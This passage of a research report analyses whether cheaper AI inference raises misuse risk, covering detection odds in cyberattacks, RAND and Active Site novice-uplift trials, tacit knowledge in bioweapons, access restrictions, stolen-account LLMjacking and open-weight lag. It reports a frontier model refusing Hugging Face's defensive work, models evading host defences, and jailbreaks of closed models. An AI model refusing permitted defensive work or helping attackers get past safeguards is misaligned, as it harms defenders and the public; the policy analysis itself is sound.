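| 50% | 4% | 18% | 67% |

When failures go unnoticed, even the weakest model eventually succeeds, so the only limit is the cost of the attempts. If each failure instead has a 5% chance of being detected and ending the attacker's access, a model that succeeds on 2% of attempts gets in 29% of the time, and one that succeeds on 50% gets in 95% of the time. An attacker using the weaker model makes about 14 attempts on average before getting in or losing access. At $85 each, these cost about $1,230. A tenfold price cut would save about $1,100 but leave the chance of success at 29%.

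Longer attempts have a similar drawback. An agent that uses more tokens inside a network usually takes more actions, and each action might set off an alarm. Suppose every million tokens of activity carried a 1% chance of detection. A run of 10 million tokens would then go unnoticed 90% of the time, and a run of 100 million only 37% of the time. On AISI's undefended ranges, that tenfold increase in tokens improved performance by at most 59%, which wouldn't make up for the greater risk of detection.

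Nobody has published a reliable figure for *d*, but models do seem to leave traces. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) cites the view of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in March 2026, before the release of Mythos Preview, that attacks by current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of tests from June, found that models could alter their attacks to get past the defences on individual machines, but that they left warning signals when they did so. The models' results also varied a great deal from run to run. That variation is a reason to retry on an undefended network, but on a defended one each bad run gives someone another chance to notice the attack.

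The risk also depends on what the defender has installed. AISI had models look for weaknesses in a staging copy of its research platform. By Crosley's account, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity, while a more advanced monitor flagged some of it as abnormal. For the same model, *d* could therefore be close to zero at one company and much higher at another.

Heelan accepts that this limits his prediction. He distinguishes work an attacker can do in private from work that has to take place on the victim's systems. An agent can write an exploit on the attacker's own computer, fail a thousand times and use only the version that works. When it is getting into a live network, moving through it, staying there or taking data out, one wrong action could end the operation. He writes that his experiment provides less evidence about these tasks.

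He suggests watching legitimate work that has the same problem. Companies employ engineers to keep their live computer systems running, and an agent doing this work could cause lasting damage with one bad command. If companies start successfully selling agents that do it unsupervised, models can probably handle the live part of a break-in too. As of January, he knew of no company that had fully automated the work.

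Rehearsing in private can still improve the odds of a live attack. Suppose an attacker spends $1,000 on inference to rehearse against a copy of the victim's software, raising the success rate of each live attempt from 2% to 50%. If each failed attempt has a 5% chance of being detected, and the attacker keeps trying until then, the chance of getting in rises from 29% to 95%. If inference became ten times cheaper, the rehearsal would cost $100, which could matter to an attacker with little money. But rehearsal works only if the copy resembles the real target. Anyone can download Firefox, but a company's network is much harder to copy because it has its own settings, passwords and monitoring.

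## Does cheap inference remove the need for skill?

Someone attacking a live network has to know which actions will get them detected, and that judgement usually comes from experience. Before language models, people without it had to spend years learning or hire someone who had it. If a model can supply that judgement for a few dollars, many more people will be able to attack. That could matter far more than making attacks cheaper for people who could already carry them out.

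### The same challenges, with chatbots and with agents

RAND, an American research organisation, has tested this twice with the same hacking challenges. AISI commissioned the first study, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted challenges that formed three complete attack chains. Half could use leading 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI.

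On the easiest chain, AI raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points for participants with a technical background. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the differences could be due to chance. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, but that difference could also be due to chance.

These results don't rule out a useful effect. If the participants had been split equally into novice and technical groups with and without AI, each of the four groups would have had about 39 people. With completion rates near 50%, a difference between two groups of that size would have to exceed about 22 points to be statistically significant. An 18-point gain could therefore be real, and it would be large for an attacker.

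Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", because the AI seemed to give people basic skills and a reason to keep going more than it helped them with the later steps. Refusals also slowed people down. Half of the people with AI had a model refuse a query, and 40% of those people needed at least three follow-ups.

RAND then gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for running its models as agents, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, whereas the human participants had eight hours. The instructions contained no real hacking knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

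Inference was cheap both times. A participant who spent eight hours only reading a chatbot's replies, at 250 words a minute, would read about 120,000 words, or roughly 160,000 tokens. At GPT-5.5's output price of $30 per million tokens, that would cost about $5. Hidden reasoning and repeated input would add to the bill, but it would deter few people who wanted to break into a network.

Someone working with a chatbot can use only as many tokens as they can read, understand and act on, so they gain little from being able to buy more when prices fall. An agent reads and acts on its own output, so its owner can pay for more work without doing any of it themselves.

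### What RAND's comparison can't separate

Between the two studies, the models improved, and they also went from advising a person to doing the work themselves. RAND doesn't report the two tests needed to separate these effects, one with the 2025 models working as agents and one with people using the 2026 models as chatbots.

Better models probably account for part of the change, since newer agents also got much further than older ones on AISI's ranges with the same token budget. But a better model in a chat window still depends on a person to type the commands, report the results accurately and notice when something has gone wrong.

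RAND's own researchers ran Claude Code, and they knew enough to recognise a stuck process. Sperisen and colleagues accept that installing and running the tool may daunt some people, though they expect chatbots to help with that. They also saw one model use progress that a different model had left behind on a target, so the time and cost for that challenge are lower than a fresh start would have needed.

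None of the targets had active defenders. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that unskilled people can probably exploit many unpatched systems now or very soon. Their results support this for unmonitored systems, but don't show that a novice's agent could stay unnoticed in a monitored network. RAND recommends that future tests include defenders who can detect and counter an attack, although such tests cost more and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

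Other evidence suggests that skill still helps people who use agents. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a three-day contest run by the training company Hack The Box, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 didn't. Agents made experienced teams considerably more productive, but results were weaker for less skilled teams. Teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so those that did may have differed in other ways. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh likewise found that AI coding assistants mostly help already skilled cybercriminals.

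Longer-term evidence from teaching suggests the opposite. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) examined six years of data from Carnegie Mellon University's online hacking challenges. Starting in 2023, participants' scores bunched together and they solved challenges faster, and both trends became much stronger up to 2026. Kearns and colleagues interpret this as a growing gap between performance and expertise. The two findings may be compatible if an agent can finish the easier challenges for any user, but the harder ones still need a user who can tell when the agent has gone wrong.

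### Skill that is hard to write down

An agent can carry out an entire cyberattack because every step takes place on a computer. Making a biological or chemical weapon involves physical work, which a language model can only describe. How much those descriptions help depends on how much of the necessary skill people can put into words.

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn through practice and find hard to write down. A cook who knows by touch when dough is ready may be unable to explain to a beginner how to tell. In a biology laboratory, tacit knowledge includes keeping work free of contamination and judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

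Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University, has made the best-known case that the need for tacit knowledge limits the development of biological weapons. Organisms respond to their surroundings and to how they are handled, so a written method that works for one team may fail for another. Weapons programmes have therefore been slow and expensive, and have rarely achieved what their sponsors hoped, regardless of spending. She thinks the greatest barrier is lack of access to people with the right knowledge.

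She also stresses organisation. Expertise is spread over many people, who have to work together long enough to learn from their failures, and secrecy or bad management can prevent that. Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview with her, gives these as reasons why biological programmes face different problems from nuclear ones. If she is right, money helps less than it seems to, because it can pay for equipment and salaries much faster than it can produce a competent team.

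### A cult with millions of dollars

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo ran the most extensive biological weapons programme of any known non-state group. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, and it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. A team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, later interviewed senior members, some of them on death row. Philipp Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that study, reviews its findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

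The cult attempted attacks with two biological agents between 1990 and 1993, and apparently harmed nobody. Several of its members were accidentally exposed to what it had made and reported no ill effects. The cult probably never had a dangerous organism or toxin, and Bleek thinks other failures would have stopped it even if it had. Its leader eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

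Aum had some relevant training as well as money. One senior member was a doctor, and the head of the programme had done doctoral work in virology. But he wasn't a microbiologist and lacked practical experience with the bacteria he was trying to grow, and his expertise in virology didn't carry over to them.

Aum's chemical programme went much further than its biological one. Aum made the nerve agent sarin and killed people with it more than once, most notoriously on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig as explaining that growing bacteria needs "a hands-on feel", whereas an appropriately trained chemist can follow a recipe. Aum therefore caused deaths with chemical weapons but apparently none with biological ones, although it had the same funds to draw on for both.

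Danzig's distinction suggests that written advice from a model could be more useful in chemistry than in biology, at least to someone with the right training. The advice doesn't remove the need for that training, and even Aum's chemists failed in several attempts to assassinate individuals.

Aum is also a poor guide to what a more competent group could do. Bleek attributes its failure as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task. The cult kept moving between projects, neglected technical problems and once dismantled its facilities because it expected a police raid. A model might have corrected some of the cult's mistakes, but it would have been less help with a leader who changed his mind on a whim or with the need to hide.

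### AI help in a real laboratory

The largest public test of whether AI makes up for missing laboratory skill took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

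Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone and without instructions, using harmless materials, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block such requests. The main outcome was completion of three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

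| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial, all three tasks | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Predicted by experts and forecasters, all three tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result, all three tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Result, growing cells only | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Four people completed all three tasks with AI, and five in the internet group did so without it. With so few successes, the trial can't measure the effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times it. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

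Partial progress gives more information. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and its members who succeeded at growing cells did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

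Token use had no clear relation to success. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, which would cost $42 at $30 per million. Among people with AI, those who used more tokens per session weren't significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. That comparison is weak, because people may ask for more help when they are struggling, and the estimate doesn't rule out a sizeable benefit. Still, anyone in the group could have used more tokens for free, and most used far fewer than the heaviest user.

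Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI became less confident in it, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped them. Video shows what a healthy culture looks like or how to hold an instrument, which text conveys poorly. Participants could send photographs to the models, but 40% never did.

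Unlike a real attacker, participants in the trial didn't have to set up a laboratory, acquire materials or combine the tasks into one project. But a real attacker could take longer than the trial's eight weeks, practise with AI beforehand and use a better model.

The result surprised many specialists. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, published an account by one of the trial's authors, who says the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. He also warns that the trial tested only one threat, a novice doing laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. A trial of whether AI helps a team of experts design something new would be much harder to run.

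### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

In November 2026, researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, challenged the inference that a low success rate with AI proves tacit knowledge was the obstacle. They had reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans), concentrates on the DNA task, which began with choosing components and a method, a step that a person could do entirely on a computer.

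In the reanalysis, only 29 people in the AI group made a final attempt that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Under the original coding, 56 of the 60 people in that group who requested materials had asked for the right ones, so the success rate was 21% and about four-fifths seemed to have failed at the bench. But many had requested several components, some right and some wrong, and then used a wrong combination.

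Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong advice at this stage. If all 60 people had received a correct plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate as the 29 who had a workable one, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who spotted the right plan may also have been more careful workers. Of those 29 people, 17 still failed, so hands-on work remained an obstacle even when the advice was sound.

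The success rates for growing cells support part of this argument. Specialists had expected that task to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the novices did it with only the internet. Some skills that experts describe as tacit may therefore be quite easy to learn from videos and repeated attempts. Far more people failed the DNA task, which depended more on correct planning.

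A lower price wouldn't have corrected the bad advice. If a model gives a wrong answer, a novice can ask it ten more times for a few cents, but still has to recognise the right answer. In a hacking challenge, the computer quickly shows whether an attempt worked, whereas a planning mistake in the laboratory may not show for days and can look just like clumsy handling.

### Biology on a computer

Novices gained much more from AI when the whole task was on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of difficult biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Ten people without a scientific background did the written tasks, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47, who had scientific training and programming experience, did long coding tasks either with AI or without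 it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

AI made the novices 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI did better than experts with only the internet on three of the four question sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert results. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, so the comparison overstates how close the novices came to expert ability.

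The size of the multiple also reflects a low starting point. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the study, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%, so novices with AI still got most answers wrong. Whether 17% is dangerous depends on how someone uses the answers. Being right one time in six may be enough when a computer can check each answer, but a long experiment that needs several answers to all be right would usually fail.

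Models working alone often did better than novices with access to the same models. The novices were apparently overruling good answers, asking poor questions or failing to use what they received. This resembles the difference between RAND's two studies. It suggests that removing the person can improve the result when a model can do the whole task, though in a laboratory somebody still has to do the physical work.

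Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) reach a similar conclusion from a wider review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. They find that AI does help, but mainly with digital work, and physical execution remains a substantial barrier. They also caution against directly comparing effect sizes, because the studies range from written questions to hands-on experiments, so the 4.16-fold and 1.42-fold figures shouldn't be treated as measurements on a single scale.

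### What newer models might change

Every model in the Active Site trial is now more than a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the consequential mistakes that had misled participants, and handled badly written questions better. They expect a new trial might find a larger benefit, but they base this prediction on the quality of the models' advice. In November 2026 they still described laboratory trials with more advanced models as future work.

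Newer models tested by themselves are still weak at choosing the next experiment. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested five agents on 20 decisions from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. Each agent saw the evidence available at the time and had to choose what experiment to run next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on the laboratory's actual decisions.

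The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the relevant knowledge. An experienced scientist could give such a hint, but a novice probably couldn't. Astra and Opus scored almost the same on these decisions, although Astra took a median of 5 minutes per task and Opus took 35.

LabBench comes from Gamow Labs, a start-up looking for laboratory partners, and each agent attempted each task only once. The laboratory's decision may not have been the only sensible one, in which case the scores are too low. But working scientists report something similar. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it at the bench.

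Robots could eventually do some of the physical work. Chan and colleagues describe a system in which AI agents controlled a two-armed robot to carry out routine cell culture about as well as people did. That would remove part of the need for manual skill, but the user would have to own the robot or get access to a laboratory that has one, and lower token prices don't make either cheaper.

### Can a model teach tacit knowledge?

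Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, dispute the assumption that building biological weapons requires tacit knowledge, or skills people can't put into words. They point to people without formal expertise who completed difficult technical projects, including the Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out a bombing in 2011. They also argue that the usual tests overlook how AI helps people who already have some skill.

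The Norwegian case shows that a determined amateur can build a bomb alone. But bomb-making is chemistry, which by Danzig's account depends less on a feel for living material than biology does. The bomber's manifesto also advocated biological weapons, but Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that he acquired any.

Test results provide better support for Brent and McKelvey. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in laboratory work, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1%. At least some knowledge that used to pass between scientists by word of mouth is therefore now available in writing. Before the current models, Revill and Jefferson had already argued that information and communications technology was partly eroding tacit knowledge.

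In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists object that "tacit knowledge" has become a label for any know-how an experiment needs, and that the simplest way to misuse biology takes only basic laboratory skills. If so, the difficulty of advanced work gives little protection, because an attacker can choose something easier. They conclude that lab inexperience is a weak safeguard.

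*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* disputes the general view that AI makes expertise unnecessary. It argues that assessments taking this view overrate written knowledge and underrate the work of combining the stages of a weapons programme and keeping an organisation running. A person might learn each technique separately, as participants did in the Active Site trial, and still be unable to combine them.

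Modest help at every stage of a project can raise the chance of success far more than perfect help with planning alone. Suppose a project has five stages and a group has a 50% chance of getting through each. The group completes the project about 3% of the time. If a model makes success at the planning stage certain, this rises to only 6%. If the model instead raises the chance at every stage to 80%, the group completes the project 33% of the time.

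The disagreement is therefore partly about which project an attacker would attempt. Jia and colleagues consider the easiest harmful project, which may need few stages, while *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative* considers a full weapons programme. The disagreement is also about who the attacker is. Chan and colleagues expect lone attackers to gain information but remain limited by physical skill, whereas organised groups can pool their abilities and make better use of the same information.

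Forecasters expect the risk to grow more slowly than the laboratory benefit. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they estimated that a fivefold benefit from AI in a future trial would correspond to a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The same group of specialists and experienced forecasters had greatly overestimated how many novices would finish the 2025 trial, so their estimate is more informed opinion than measurement.

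### What a cost figure would have predicted

In RAND's first study, the price of inference would have predicted success for nearly everyone with AI, since they could afford the $5 or so it cost, but almost all of them failed at the harder chains. The trend in prices would have been no better a predictor. At Epoch's average rate of decline, the chatbots of August 2025 would have become about 5.5 times cheaper by April 2026, which would have saved each participant around $4 on the same chatbot.

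Cost per success would have been a better guide if someone had measured it again for each new model and set-up. For a person using a 2025 chatbot on the harder chains, it was extremely high or impossible to calculate, because there were almost no successes. For an agent in 2026 it was under $20, because the agent could do the whole job. Only the 2026 figure is a reasonable estimate of what an unskilled attacker would have to pay, at least against an undefended target.

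In the laboratory trial, nearly all of the cost was people's time. The 77 participants with AI had up to 156 hours each, or about 12,000 hours in total, and four of them finished the core tasks. Each success therefore took roughly 3,000 hours, worth $60,000 at an assumed $20 an hour. Even if everyone had used as many tokens as the heaviest user, inference would have cost only about $800 per success. A tenfold fall in the price of inference would have reduced the total cost, not counting the laboratory and materials, by 1.2%.

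A prediction based on Aum's spending would also have been wrong. The cult could afford both its chemical and biological programmes, but only the chemical one killed anyone. A group with that much money today could buy more AI advice than its members could read, so a further fall in price would not help it. A more accurate model might help if it caught the errors that Aum's specialists missed, and so might another member with years of experience growing bacteria.

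## Does access to a model matter more than its price?

An attacker with plenty of money may still be unable to get a model's help. Others may have to pay for replacement accounts or special hardware before they can get the model to do a harmful task. An attacker's effective price is the total cost of getting the task done, which can be far above the list price, or close to zero with a stolen account.

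### The attacker's effective price

Cost per success was *C*/*R* when every attempt cost *C* and succeeded with probability *R*. Suppose now that the model accepts only a fraction *q* of requests, and that refusals use almost no tokens. Each request also has a probability *b* of getting the attacker banned, and a new account costs *K*. The attacker spends *F* in advance to get access, and this pays for *n* successes. One success takes an average of 1/*R* accepted requests, or 1/(*qR*) requests in all, so

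$$\text{effective cost per success} = \frac{C}{R} + \frac{bK}{qR} + \frac{F}{n}$$

The first term is inference and the other two are access. If *q* is zero, no budget is large enough.

The table uses invented numbers. On the closed model, an attempt costs $10 and succeeds 10% of the time. On an ordinary account, the model accepts 5% of requests, 20% of requests lead to a ban, and a new account costs $50. The thief faces the same refusals and bans but doesn't pay for inference. An attempt on the weaker, open-weight model costs $4 and succeeds 5% of the time, and setting it up for ten successes costs $1,200.

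| Route | Inference | Access | Total | Total if inference is ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer whom the developer has vetted | $100 | $0 | $100 | $10 |
| Ordinary account | $100 | $2,000 | $2,100 | $2,010 |
| Stolen account | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Open-weight model | $80 | $120 | $200 | $128 |

A tenfold price cut saves the vetted customer 90% but saves the attacker with an ordinary account only 4%. If the model accepted half of that attacker's requests instead of 5%, the attacker's total cost would fall from $2,100 to $300 with no change in price.

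If both models can do the task, an attacker will use the cheaper one, which here is the open-weight model at $200. Stricter monitoring of the closed model would then make no difference to them, much as Musser found for propaganda. But if only the closed model can do the task, the attacker has to pay about $2,000 or give up.

### Who gets to use the strongest models

Developers increasingly offer different customers different versions of a model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The two would score equally on a test of underlying ability, but Mythos would be much more useful to someone planning to break into a computer system, if they could get Anthropic's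 approval or an approved customer's login.

OpenAI also requires customers to register to use its models that are best at writing exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. GPT-5.6 Sol scored much higher on a verified account, which suggests that such checks can change what a customer gets for the same list price.

Anthropic offered no public version of Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company wanted to give trusted defenders a head start. Those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The model had a list price during that time, but most attackers couldn't buy access.

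The head start was short. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is also good at building complete exploits, and Fasano and colleagues judge that it was released without meaningful safeguards. Z.ai restricted access at first. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes a programme that let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks, after which anyone could download them.

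In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that open-weight models had already made it pointless to restrict Mythos. Anthropic's later tests suggest that this claim was about two months early. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports the results on 100 tasks that involved taking full control of open-source programs. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model when Uren wrote, completed none. Mythos Preview completed 6% and GLM-5.3 completed 4%, a difference too small to show which is better.

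Price would have been a misleading guide to this change, because the newer model could do something dangerous that the older one couldn't, but it also cost more. On a general set of work tasks, GLM-5.3 cost $0.68 per task at its highest setting, about 55% more than GLM-5.2's $0.44.

### When somebody else pays

Attackers can also use someone else's account. In May 2024, the security company Sysdig reported that thieves were using stolen logins for cloud services, where companies rent computing power, to access language models. The thieves checked whether the logins worked with any of ten AI services and apparently planned to sell the access to other criminals, whose use would be billed to the account's owner (Brucato 2024, *LLMjacking*).

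He calculated how large that bill could be for Claude 2, which cost an average of $0.016 per thousand tokens. The cloud provider allowed up to 500,000 tokens a minute in each of four regions:

$$\frac{500{,}000}{1{,}000}\times \$0.016\times 60\times 24\times 4 = \$46{,}080 \text{ a day}$$

This is a worst case, not a recorded loss. It amounts to 2.88 billion tokens a day, enough for 28 of the 100-million-token runs that AISI uses on its cyber ranges. The thief spends only what it took to get the login.

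Brucato points out that high prices normally give developers a reason to use tokens efficiently, but thieves don't have that reason. A paying attacker would look for the budget with the lowest cost per success. A thief can let every attempt run as long as it might still succeed, restricted by the account's usage limits and how long its owner takes to notice. A tenfold drop in token prices would reduce the victim's losses without saving the thief any money.

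Sysdig's second report, *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*, found that these thefts had become more common over the following four months. CyberInsider reports a tenfold rise in requests by July 2024 and possible costs to a victim of over $100,000 a day. Many of the users were in countries such as Russia, where the large AI companies restrict access, so some may have been able to afford a subscription but unable to buy one.

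Most of the requests made with stolen logins were for role-play, so the thefts are evidence of demand for access, not of many AI-assisted attacks. A stolen login removes the bill and hides the user's identity, but the model can still refuse to help with an attack.

Lower list prices should make an ordinary stolen account less valuable, because buyers could more easily pay for their own. Restricting a model should make accounts that can use it more valuable. For example, a Mythos 5.2 login could be worth far more to a criminal than the tokens it can buy.

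### Similar ability, different safeguards

GLM-5.2 rivalled leading American models on security tasks at roughly half the running cost, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). That saves an attacker only about $40 on a 100-million-token run, so being able to run the model without a commercial provider probably matters more.

SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, tested whether the models would help with hazardous tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hazardous tasks in either subject, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark with it. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 to be about as good at hacking as Opus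 4.6, but found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits.

A refusal rate doesn't measure how hard it is for a determined person to get the model's help anyway. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of general ways around the safeguards of two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developer of a closed model can fix such weaknesses once it learns of them, and ban the people who used them. Z.ai can do the same on its own service, but not for copies of GLM-5.2 on other people's machines.

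Refusals also hinder defenders. When the model-sharing platform Hugging Face was under attack in July 2026, a commercial frontier model refused to help, so the company turned to the open-weights model GLM-5.2, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). A large company could presumably have paid for either model, but it lacked permission to use the closed one for this work.

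Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can then stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Each could be right about different defenders, since a technology company can set up an open-weight model in the middle of an attack, while a hospital may have nobody who knows how.

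### Removing dangerous material from training

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can't rely on monitoring or bans, but it can try to make the model worse at harmful tasks before release. Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the effect on one hacking test.

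| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro before the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro after the removal | 81% |

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, considers it unusual for a company to describe such a reduction so frankly when it launches a model. But the released model lost only about a sixth of the 57.5 points that the new version had gained over Kimi K3.

The effect of the 9.5-point loss on an attacker depends on how the model lost those points. If it became slightly less reliable on every task, cost per success would rise by about 12% (90.5 / 81 ≈ 1.12), and falling prices would cancel that increase in about 16 days at Epoch's average rate. If it instead became unable to do some tasks at all, cheaper inference wouldn't restore those abilities, and their removal would protect the targets of those particular attacks.

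The model was still close to the frontier after the removal, matching Mythos 5 on AISI's new network ranges. Users can also train an open-weight model further, so they may be able to restore some of what Moonshot removed.

### Falling costs and the spread of capabilities

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper computing and better algorithms. The access effect is that more people or organisations can afford to reach a given capability. The performance effect is that those who could already afford it get more capability for the same money.

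A fall in the cost of training models has two effects. Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability costs $100 million, and a leading company has $1 billion to spend while a smaller one has $10 million. If training becomes ten times more efficient, the ability costs $10 million, so the smaller company can afford it. This is the access effect. The leader's $1 billion also buys what would have cost $10 billion before, which is the performance effect. The leader still has 100 times as much to spend, so it is likely to develop the next dangerous ability first.

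The leading developer's release choices matter because, while no one else has a capability, it can decide who uses it. A smaller company that later develops the same capability makes its own choice, and an attacker needs only one developer to publish the weights.

Pilz, Heim and Brown also discuss how capabilities spread through paid online services, published weights and industrial espionage. These routes can be much faster than the access effect in training, because the user doesn't have to train a model. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, the cost of getting a model with its abilities fell from the price of training one to the price of a download and the hardware to run it.

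The performance effect doesn't necessarily protect anyone from older capabilities. A leader's better model can help defenders find flaws in a system, but a weaker model can still break in if nobody has fixed them.

### Counting months instead of dollars

If publishing a model's weights abruptly changes an attacker's effective price, the number of months until publication may predict exposure to misuse better than a price trend. Several groups have estimated this delay.

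| Estimate | Ability compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days |

The figures in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* are averages or estimates for the leading open-weight model. The hacking figure is Barry's estimate for GLM-5.3. Someone who used Epoch's general figures to plan for hacking would expect an equivalent open-weight model too soon.

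The spring and summer of 2026 offer a small test. Mythos Preview came out in April, and in July AISI put the hacking lag at 4 to 7 months, which would put an open-weight equivalent between August and November. GLM-5.3's weights came out at the end of August, within that range. Epoch's price trend would have predicted that the price of a fixed result fell by a factor of two to three over the same period, but not when anyone outside a list of approved organisations could get it.

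One success is weak evidence, especially for a forecast with a range of three months. The lag also varies between releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared each major open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days in early November to 93 days in early December, although the model hadn't changed. The lag keeps growing until someone publishes the weights of a better model. The measure leaves out closed models that companies use only internally, so a developer may know about a dangerous ability earlier than these figures suggest.

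The lag between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it is a good predictor only if companies keep publishing their best weights. If Z.ai and Moonshot stopped, the past lag would be useless as a forecast, while inference prices might keep falling. The lag also overstates the delay for attackers who can already misuse a closed model through an ordinary or stolen account. It works best for abilities that some developers keep behind strict safeguards and others are likely to release openly.

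AISI treats the gap as advance notice of when an ability will be available without the protections a closed developer can apply. This gives defenders a date to work towards, which a price forecast can't do for an ability attackers can't yet buy.

### Who can run a large open-weight model

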